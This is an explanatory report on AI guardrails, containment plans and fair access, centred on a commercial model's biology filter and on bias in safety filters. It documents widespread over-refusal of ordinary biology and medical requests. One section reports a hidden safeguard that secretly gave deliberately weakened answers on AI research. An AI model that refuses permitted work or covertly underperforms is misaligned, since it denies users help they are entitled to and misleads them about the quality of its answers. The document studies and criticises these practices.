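# Guardrails and Risk Containment Plans for Deployed AI, and the Fair Distribution of AI's Benefits

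## What guardrails, containment plans and fair distribution mean

An AI guardrail is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on who may use it and for what purpose. The limit can be technical (a filter that blocks certain requests), organisational (a rule that only approved laboratories may use a tool) or legal (a duty to report accidents). A risk containment plan deals with harm that the guardrails fail to prevent. It sets out how a company or public body will detect, limit and repair damage from an AI system already in use, which events start the response, and who must act.

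Governments have long mentioned such limits alongside AI's benefits. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before that November's AI Safety Summit, describes AI's "enormous opportunities" and warns of the risks of going without "appropriate guardrails". The two aims conflict more than this pairing suggests, because a limit that prevents harm also determines who can use the system and on what terms.

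### Where a guardrail can sit

Developers can add the earliest guardrails during the model's training. They can strip dangerous material from the training data, reward the model for declining harmful requests, or attack it with known tricks and train it to resist them. They can also try to erase a skill afterwards, which is known as unlearning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, rates these methods as useful but not reliable. Data filtering makes errors at scale. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Unlearning can damage related abilities that people wanted to keep.

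A developer can also filter the requests going into a model, the answers coming out, or both. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into allowed and blocked. One example is the biology filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Bengio and colleagues call content filters very effective against accidents and misuse, though filters need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them.

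Account and identity checks apply to the user rather than the text. A company can ban a user, require proof of identity, or limit a stronger model to people whose purpose it has verified. Permissions on tools matter most for AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent in a sandbox cannot post to the internet or edit files outside a set area, which makes it safer but rules out any job that requires those actions. Some deployers require a human to approve each important step, but people tend to trust automated advice too much, and many decisions come too fast for a person to review.

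Law is separate from guardrails, containment plans and fair distribution. It can require companies to publish safety plans or report serious incidents, as California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act do.

### The two errors of a filter

A filter can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a miss. Each error has its own rate, and the denominators differ:

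- False positive rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests
- Miss rate = harmful requests let through ÷ all harmful requests

A classifier typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer picks the threshold at which blocking begins. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, because a nurse and a poisoner may ask how a toxin works in nearly the same words. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks more requests of both kinds, and raising it blocks fewer of both. To miss fewer harmful requests while also blocking fewer harmless ones, the developer needs a classifier that tells the two groups apart better.

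Some invented numbers show the scale of the trade. Suppose 100,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Miss rate | Harmful requests let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 0.1% | about 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Low | 2% | about 2,000 | 5% | 5 |

The low threshold stops 35 more harmful requests and blocks about 1,900 more harmless ones, or about 54 for each extra harmful request stopped. Harmful requests are so rare that, even with a 2% error rate, about 95 in every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. That trade-off may be justified for requests for help with a pathogen, but not for requests for rude limericks.

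Developers who fear a severe harm sometimes deliberately choose a low threshold for blocking requests, accepting that it will also block a band of probably harmless ones, called the safety margin. They can use a fallback, which passes blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. This leaves the false positive rate unchanged but makes each false positive less disruptive for the user.

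Defence-in-depth, or stacking several safeguards, stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. If two filters fail independently and each misses 10% of harmful requests, only 1% get past both. If each also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they block close to 2%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since an attacker can design one jailbreak to beat every layer. Bengio and colleagues plot developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. Success rates fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

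### What a containment plan contains

Some harm will get through at any setting. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, took up the question of what a developer should do then. They wrote about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and found very little public work on the period after release. Danger can surface late for two reasons, in their account. Testing may have missed it, or somebody may find a way to make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools. They adapted a four-part process from cybersecurity (preparation, monitoring, execution, follow-up), which breaks down into seven steps:

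1. **Identify the harm.** The developer traces a broad danger to a specific route. One example in the paper is a model that puts the design of biological weapons within reach of more people.
2. **Set a trigger.** In the same example, the trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a benign organism by means of the same skills.
3. **Watch for it.** Sources include repeated tests of the released model, automated scans of requests and answers, reports from users and outside researchers, and the news.
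4. **Respond.** Containment comes first and may be as simple as disabling an account. If the pathogen design has already circulated, containment of that incident has failed, though wider restrictions can still prevent a second one. Remediation, which means fixing the model itself, takes longer.
5. **Notify.** Government agencies and other developers with similar models need to know, and so do customers, starting with those whose safety depends on the service.
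6. **Restore.** The developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, before bringing the model back. Where no repair holds, it retires the model.
7. **Learn.** Staff establish the root cause, ask why the original analysis missed it, and correct the triggers.

The plan must also specify who may act. O'Brien and colleagues point to the Andon cord at Toyota, which lets any worker on the line stop production. At 1 a.m. in one of their imagined incidents, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. A preset limit of 3% unsatisfactory responses triggers a cutoff for all but essential customers. The chief executive is asleep, so the leader of the night team consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

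### The ladder of responses

For the fourth step, O'Brien and colleagues list what they call deployment corrections. These range roughly from narrow to broad, and the broader ones generally burden more people.

| Rung | What the developer can do | Who loses something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User restrictions | Block individuals or groups, or keep access only for an approved list | The suspects, or everyone who is not on the list |
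| Frequency limits | Cap prompts per hour, users, or applications built on the model | Heavy users and businesses that rely on volume |
| Capability limits | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can handle, curb its autonomy | Everyone who needs the missing feature |
| Use limits | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut off outside tools | Whole sectors |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power it off, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Everyone, including people who use services built on it |

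Developers need not apply these measures in order, and they can combine them. In the paper's pathogen example, safety-critical customers keep the current model while everyone else goes back to the previous generation.

Containment triggers involve the same trade-off between false positives and misses, but with higher stakes. A trigger set too high lets a catastrophe continue, while one set too low can produce so many false alarms that staff stop treating alerts as emergencies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest matching the trigger to how disruptive the response is, so that slight evidence switches on an output filter but only strong evidence brings a shutdown. They also want developers to agree beforehand with customers in safety-critical fields on substitutes, such as an older model, ordinary software, or human operators. That part of the plan does the most for fairness, because without it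 the harm from a precautionary shutdown falls on the people least involved in the decision.

Two weaknesses remain. A company that withdraws its model may lose customers to a less careful competitor, which gives every company a reason to set its triggers too high. The scheme also depends on the developer controlling access, so it does not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

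Practice has lagged behind the design. Anthropic's safety policy promised incident procedures and exercises to rehearse them, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down for writing "we will develop" instead of describing existing procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, but how the members use it is unclear. China's authorities now list AI incidents alongside natural disasters and epidemics as possible sources of catastrophe, yet *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds emergency preparedness there underdeveloped too. As late as July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) described incident response across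 the field as fragmented and "sometimes improvised", and called for tested playbooks.

Organisations' responses to AI incidents are easier to document than the effects of those responses. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public incident databases, each represented by one media article, and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. They had to add four categories to an existing list of risk-reduction measures: restrictions and corrections, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. In each database, more than three quarters of the classified entries contained at least one response from the new categories. The data cover only what the press reported, and the authors warn that a reported restriction or payment may not have happened or worked. Denial still belongs on the list because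 a company that disputes a harm delays the information that regulators and the public need to stop it.

### Four meanings of fair distribution

Companies often promise to "democratise" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings of the word: wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits, and a public voice in governance. To judge guardrails, it helps to combine the first two as access and add protection from harm, which the paper does not list separately. We can then ask how any measure affects access, the sharing of profits, the public's voice in governance, and protection from harm.

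*Access* is about who can use AI or build with it. Use is very uneven. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put it above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Protection* is about who is shielded when systems fail or others misuse them. It can vary as much as access does, since some chatbots behave worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. *Income* is the money AI earns. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the US West Coast. Seger and colleagues review remedies including philanthropy, taxation and a universal basic income. Fair distribution also concerns who has *a say* in the rules.

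The same paper gives the example of AI tools that search for new medicines but can also find new toxins. Restricting such a tool to approved pharmaceutical researchers protects the public but denies nearly everyone access. Seger and colleagues think this can still be fair, provided that the resulting medicines reach anyone who needs them. The restriction doesn't ensure that, so somebody has to arrange the sharing separately. Giving the public a say can also conflict with access, because people may well vote for tighter limits.

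### Shah's framework: start from the outcome

*A Social Outcomes and Priorities centered (SOP) Framework for AI policy* (Shah, 2024) calls for guardrails, containment plans and equitable benefits in one policy design. Shah argues that policy now starts from the technology and then reacts to scandals. The main example is US state bills on deepfakes: Washington's addressed sexually explicit deepfakes, Louisiana's and South Dakota's addressed those involving minors, and New Mexico's addressed those in advertising. Shah wants lawmakers to first decide what result they want, such as public access to reliable information, and then work out what limits each use of AI requires.

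The harm from hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence, depends on where the model is used. They may do little harm in creative art but can be disastrous in defence, so a single standard of accuracy for the same model would be too strict for artists or too lax for the army. Another of Shah's examples is stronger because no single rule could work in both cases. A hiring system should not discriminate by sex or religion, but a system that audits hiring for discrimination may need to examine those characteristics, and a ban on using them built into the model would prevent the audit.

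A general-purpose model serves the artist and the army through the same interface. To treat them differently, the provider has to know who is asking and why, which leads back to identity checks. Shah warns about those too, because verification takes away users' privacy and can supply tools for surveillance.

Shah's proposals for carrying out the framework, written for the United States, fall under four functions:

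- **Information.** A non-partisan Congressional AI Office would study risks, opportunities and the effects of existing policy, and publish what it finds.
- **Technology development.** A US Data and AI Safety Agency, with powers of enforcement, would oversee how companies build AI, including their use of data, hardware and energy.
- **Legislation.** Congress would fill gaps by outcome. A law on reliable information would cover deepfakes, and also misleading claims that involve no AI.
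- **Regulation, enforcement and incentives.** Existing agencies would apply the goals in their own fields, as the road safety regulator already does for cars.

For sensitive uses, Shah adds a release process modelled on drug trials. A product would reach the public in stages as it passed agreed safety markers, and regulators would monitor it afterwards and could order a recall. This resembles the containment plan in *Deployment Corrections*, except that a public authority would make the final decision, rather than a company worried about its competitors. Shah covers the distribution of benefits in much less detail, mentioning safety nets for workers displaced by AI and incentives for socially useful research, but designing no mechanism for transferring income or computing power.

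Parts of the paper are out of date. Shah dismissed advanced AI as a distant hypothesis and wrote that existing systems had no underlying reasoning capability. Little more than a year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. The case for starting from outcomes does not depend on Shah's judgement of AI capabilities.

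None of the framework's four functions can work until people agree on which outcomes to prioritize, and Shah says that policy lacks such "a consensus social prioritization of the intended outcomes". The paper lists who should take part, including social scientists, labour representatives and the general public, but gives no rule for deciding between them when they disagree. Discussing how to train models on competing values, Bengio and colleagues say that human disagreement is inevitable and that widely accepted ways of balancing it are hard to design. Art and defence are easy cases because almost nobody disputes either verdict. A medical chatbot that is sometimes wrong is a harder case, because a patient with a good doctor loses little if a regulator forbids it, while a patient with no doctor may reasonably prefer the risk.

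## Claude Fable 5's biology filter

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it withheld almost all of the model's help with biology. People who asked about cancer got an answer from an older, weaker Claude model instead. In August the company narrowed the filter and reported that it diverted about 85% fewer requests to the older model. By September it had given the first vetted life scientists access to a version with looser limits on biology.

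### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Earlier Claude models had a filter for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said this filter might no longer be enough because well-resourced attackers might want help with very risky research and the models had become better at practical scientific work.

Its example was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to carry genes into a patient's cells. Several AI models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's new models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. That skill is valuable to gene therapy companies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

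In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic put the danger more strongly, judging that Fable 5 could give a weapon-maker "significant uplift", meaning abilities that person could not find anywhere else. It also explained that a filter cannot easily separate medicine from weapons because much of biology is dual-use, with the same steps serving both good and harmful ends. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

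It is hard to measure how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the tests are exams. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares three of them. WMDP tests textbook-style knowledge of hazards. In part of LAB-Bench, models look for errors planted in published laboratory protocols. Epoch AI considers the third, the Virology Capabilities Test, much more informative because it tests the tacit, practical knowledge that someone would need to produce an animal virus.

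Models keep improving on such tests. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below their predecessors, but only because developers have made them refuse risky tasks; they still do better on the tasks they answer. Novices also do better with AI on computer-based tasks. In one comparison, people with a language model did about four times as well on biosecurity-related tasks as people with only the internet. Results from physical laboratories, where a weapon-maker would have to succeed, are more mixed.

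Anthropic's conclusions depend heavily on expert judgement. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the company's chemical and biological risk assessment for a successor model, Mythos 5.1, found the evidence largely subjective. Anthropic had given outside organisations an early version to test for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk. The public therefore has to rely mainly on the company's account of the danger that justified the block.

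### How the filter works

Anthropic described the process when it revised the filter in August:

1. Staff write what the company calls a constitution for the classifier, a set of rules that separate blocked content from permitted content. For the revision they spelled out harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments.
2. They develop training examples from those rules.
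3. They train the classifier on the examples and check that it still responds to harmful and dual-use material. Once in service, it screens both what users ask for and what Fable 5 produces.
4. They set the boundary with a safety margin of probably harmless questions, which at launch covered nearly everything in biology.
5. They choose the fallback model for flagged requests. At launch it was Claude Opus 4.8, and for biology it is now Opus 5.

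According to Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation stays with Opus after a fallback until the user switches back, so later answers may be weaker too. Switching back may set off the filter again, because the original question is still in the conversation. The classifier also checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. Developers who use Claude through its API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request produces no answer.

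Customers who pay by usage can be charged even when the filter blocks a request by mistake. Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier stops before any answer begins, and charges separately for the Opus answer. It charges for the blocked requests to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but does not charge for cybersecurity blocks at the same stage. It justifies the biology charge by saying that biology is among the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, though the help page gives no rates.

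### What an average of under 5% meant for biologists

At launch, Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions. That average covers all topics and users, including the many who never mention biology. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the filter diverted all of them, the overall rate could still be under 5%, but biologists would be unable to use the model for their work.

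Outside tests collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggest that something close to this happened. The independent tester Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback answers included. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score dropped to 55.56%, and the model fell from second place to 94th.

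The gap between those two scores also shows why the filter's effect varied so much between users. Opus 4.8 could evidently handle many of the blocked exam questions, but it did less well on longer jobs. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% where Fable 5 did the work and 17.6% where the safeguards diverted it to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so this is only a rough measure of how much a fallback lowers performance.

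The filter blocked many harmless requests. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a reporter asking about types of cancer and how cancer misinformation spreads online. Claude switched to Opus 4.8 and displayed a notice that the filter might flag "safe, normal content as well". Claburn's *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (The Register, 2026) reported similar complaints from customers the day after the launch.

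Claburn's article takes its title from a complaint by Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* summarises his bug report. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model switched to Opus on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which Famulare had typed only "hello!". The model had read no files by then, but the classifier also checks stored memory, which is one possible cause. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the word "cancer" alone set off the filter. Another user asked Anthropic to permit work on software for managing non-research laboratories.

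These are individual complaints, and people whose sessions went smoothly had no reason to file one. But they show that the filter affected some users much more than the average user. Someone curious about cancer could use the Opus answer instead, but a disease modeller could hardly use the new model at all, even for greetings.

### The hidden limit on AI research

Users could at least see when the biology filter had intervened, but a separate safeguard gave no notice. When the system detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 would still respond but give deliberately worse answers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that this safeguard was described in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, where Anthropic discloses safety information.

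According to the system card, the system could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model (pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction), or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Those percentages are tiny, but secrecy made each false positive worse. A person who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question, use another product or complain, but a researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer may conclude that their idea was bad, or spend days looking for a bug the model could have fixed. Users outside the 0.03% also can't tell whether a poor answer was deliberate.

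The critics included people who usually support AI safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the policy strengthened the argument that safety talk is a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, said researchers who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier AI research while weakening it for everyone else doing that research.

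Anthropic ended the secrecy within a day of the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself and gave two reasons, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems, and it did not want foreign adversaries to use the model to improve their chips and erode the American lead.

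In response to the critics, Anthropic made the limit visible but did not remove it. Howard's objection still applies, because a visible limit gives Anthropic the same advantage over outside researchers as a hidden one. The help page now describes the limit as covering a narrow set of tasks, including the design of AI chips and the infrastructure for training a model across many machines.

### What the 85% figure measures

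Anthropic announced the new biology classifier on 7 August, after a US export-control order had taken Fable 5 offline for part of June. People could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and clinicians could get more help with their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

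Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. The August post reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products in the company's own testing. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next model, applies the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This second claim is narrower, and it could be true even if a virologist saw almost no improvement. Neither version includes blocks by the other classifiers, so people whose work also involves security would have seen a smaller overall change.

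Neither announcement gives the miss rate. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not say how often it failed to. The launch post described over 1,000 hours of outside attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards, but gave no comparable result for biology.

An example with invented rates shows why the missing number matters. Suppose users ask a million questions, ten of them harmful. The launch filter catches 95% of the harmful questions and blocks 5% of the harmless ones. The revision cuts false positives by 85%, to 0.75% of harmless questions, and there are two possibilities for the harmful ones.

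| Invented filter | Harmless questions blocked | Harmful questions stopped | Harmful questions let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch: 5% false positives, 95% caught | about 50,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Revised, catches as many: 0.75% false positives, 95% caught | about 7,500 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Revised, catches fewer: 0.75% false positives, 70% caught | about 7,500 | 7 | 3 |

At launch, the filter blocks about 5,300 harmless questions for each harmful one it stops. If the revised filter catches just as many harmful questions, that number falls to about 790, and users benefit with no loss of safety. But the company could still announce 85% fewer false positives even if the catch rate dropped to 70%, which would let six times as many harmful questions through.

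Anthropic says that its new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which would make the better outcome plausible. It could support this claim by publishing the share of harmful questions that each version caught on the same test, without revealing the questions. Real attacks would be harder to count. The company cannot know how many of the people it blocked intended harm, and an attacker it blocked may have gone to another developer's model.

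### The Life Sciences Verification Program

A classifier that processes only the text cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question, so Anthropic also checks who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Claude models with biology safeguards designed for research and development, while the other safeguards stay in place. These models include Claude Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable but looser limits for approved users.

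The capability at stake is considerable. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

Outside biologists waited longer for access than the launch post had implied. In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a biology programme "in the coming weeks". In September, it reported that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government, and hoped to open enrolment to more scientists soon. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations, so a virologist at a hospital in Nairobi or São Paulo could not get access, whatever their credentials. Anthropic planned to coordinate expansion abroad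 with the US government.

Life science researchers can now apply through the programme for the current model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may rule out organisations with strict confidentiality rules. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure instead. In the meantime, eligible security customers can keep existing agreements under which Anthropic retains no data, but the company mentions no such exception for life scientists. People outside the profession are also unlikely to qualify. For example, a parent investigating a child's rare disease may have an excellent reason to ask about molecular design but no employer to vouch for them.

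*Expanding support for scientists* describes two ways Anthropic subsidises research: a team plan for principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, and grants of up to $50,000 in credits per project, for which any researcher may apply. Both lower the price of Claude but leave the filter unchanged, so an unverified biologist who wins a grant still gets Opus for research questions, while a physicist with the same grant can use Fable for nearly everything.

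### Early release and its cost to medical research

Anthropic defends the broad block by arguing that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months while it built a better classifier. This argument is strong for the first weeks, because the release left biologists no worse off than a delay would have. When the filter blocked their requests, they got Opus 4.8, which they would have been using anyway during a delay. They could also use Fable 5 for other work, when the filter did not misfire.

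The argument weakens the longer the temporary measure lasts. Six months after the launch, a large fraction of dual-use biology questions still fall back to an Opus model, even from Fable 5.2. Users also lose more capability with each fallback as the newer models improve. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. Fable 5.2 has since reached 74.6%, but the biology questions it may not answer still go to Opus 5. A delay would have ended for everybody at once, whereas a broad block lets Anthropic serve its other customers while biologists wait. Anthropic therefore has less reason to hurry, although drug companies are attractive customers too.

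The filter restricts some medical researchers more than others. Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 from the start, and the company says the model made parts of their drug design work about ten times faster. In one study, nine of the 14 targets yielded strong candidates, which Anthropic is now investigating. There is a safety reason to start with employees, who are easier to trust with a dangerous tool than strangers. But Anthropic has a conflict of interest, because it is looking for drug candidates while deciding which other researchers may use its best tool for finding them. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and an appeal to somebody outside the company would make that conflict easier to accept.

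The August revision helped the users whom false positives had harmed least. Opus could already explain a blood test or the types of cancer reasonably well, so false positives on those questions mattered little. They were also the easiest to remove, because such questions look nothing like weapons work. Virologists' questions do resemble weapons work, so a better classifier can help them only to a limited extent. The speed and reach of the verification programme matter far more to them than another cut in the false positive rate.

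## Filters that fail some groups and languages more than others

Anthropic's biology filter affected people who work in one subject the most. Guardrails can also treat people differently when they ask for the same thing. Since 2019, researchers have found large gaps in how often filters and chatbots block harmless messages or miss harmful ones, depending on who is writing, whom the message is about and which language it is in. By 2026, some of these gaps had nearly closed in the best commercial models, but others remain in how filters handle English dialects, in the detection of abuse against women, and in small open-weight models used in African languages.

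### Early experiments, 2019 to 2024

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers and widely used to train hate-speech filters. One had about 25,000 tweets and the other about 100,000. They estimated which tweets were in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. Tweets in the dialect were much more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

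They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. Commercial tools made similar errors. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, though speakers of the dialect consider neither sentence toxic.

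Chatbots can also be biased by what users tell them about themselves. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short introduction from an invented user. They used only borderline requests, which the model refused for some users and not for others. It refused to argue a conservative position for 76% of liberal users and 44% of conservative ones. When asked to argue a liberal position, it refused 68% of conservatives and 40% of liberals. When users asked for restricted information, it refused women more often than men, and Asian-Americans more often than other ethnic groups.

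The political results are more reliable than those for gender and ethnicity. ChatGPT wrote only five introductions for each identity. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, refusals of restricted information differed significantly between the sets. The wording of an introduction may therefore explain part of the gap between groups. Political refusals did not vary in this way.

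In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models harmless questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of them when given a biography describing the user as a less educated, non-native English speaker, and 3.61% when given none. Some of the refusals concerned anatomy and women's health. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap in refusals, but all three models answered the misconception questions less accurately for these users. The invented biographies verged on caricature, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but chatbots with a memory feature can collect the same details over many conversations.

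### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal errors

A developer who checks only overall accuracy may miss such gaps. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the larger collection was right about 81.4% of tweets in African American English and 82.7% of those in white-aligned English. But it wrongly called 26.0% of the tweets in African American English abusive, against 4.5% for white-aligned English, which put harmless posts in African American English at greater risk of removal. It made the opposite mistake more often with white-aligned English, passing 30.5% of tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or spam as ordinary, against 4.2% in African American English.

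An invented example shows why this is hard to fix. Groups A and B each send 1,000 messages through the same filter, 800 harmless and 200 harmful.

| Setting | Group | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages missed | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold for everyone | A | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 10% |
| One threshold for everyone | B | 8 (1%) | 92 (46%) | 10% |
| A's threshold raised to match B's false positive rate | A | 8 (1%) | 112 (56%) | 12% |
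| A's threshold raised to match B's miss rate | A | 16 (2%) | 92 (46%) | 10.8% |

With one threshold for both groups, the filter misclassifies 10% of each group's messages, but it blocks group A's harmless messages five times as often as group B's. The developer can raise A's threshold until the false positive rates match, but the filter then misses 56% of A's harmful messages and 46% of B's. If the developer matches the miss rates instead, the filter still blocks A's harmless messages twice as often as B's.

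Separate thresholds fail here because the filter is worse at telling harmful messages from harmless ones when group A writes them. If it were equally good at this for both groups and only scored all of A's messages too high, a separate threshold could equalise both error rates. Otherwise, the developer has to improve the filter or choose which error rate to equalise. Separate thresholds also require the developer to know each person's group, which could mean guessing people's race from their writing.

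### Which gaps have closed

Models have improved most clearly in how they treat harmless statements that mention a minority. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on 421 sentence templates, changing only the group named (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). The seven groups included women, Black people, Muslims and immigrants. Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared. The differences in the wider test suite came mainly from reclaimed slurs (insults a group has adopted for its own use), which the suite includes for only some groups.

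Hy4 still missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Researchers reported the same weakness in older filters in 2021. Wang and Song also had the models explain their decisions. In 22 of the 30 templates where they compared Hy4's explanations, it described hatred of women as personal dislike or an attack on one individual, but described the same words about another group as an attack on that group. The pattern is consistent, though such explanations may not reveal how a model decides.

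Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. It caused one model to miss more abuse of immigrants, whom the definition did not mention.

Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two open-weight models in *Dialect vs Demographics* and found that a user's stated identity affected one of them. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to decline a sentence-completion task when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. Alibaba's Qwen never refused. Nearly 98% of the failures that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so Gemma's gap may reflect poor instruction-following as much as a guardrail. Instructions in African American English or Singapore's Singlish, by contrast, drew fewer refusals, but the answers were less cautious and more negative in tone, especially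 about politics and religion.

Filters have improved less on English dialects. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity model's false positive rate is higher for African American English at all but the most extreme thresholds, so moving a single threshold cannot remove the gap. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports similar problems in image generators. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28.29 percentage points more often than in standard American English, though Indian English showed almost no gap. Comparable amounts of misspelling did not produce the same effect, so the filters were reacting to more than unfamiliar spelling.

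Some models' safeguards are weakest in English, contrary to the old assumption that safeguards are weakest in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 3,150 harmful prompts, spread over ten languages, to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 of Grok's. Only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed incomprehension, so its results were not simply due to a failure to understand the other languages. GPT and Claude models were mostly still less safe outside English.

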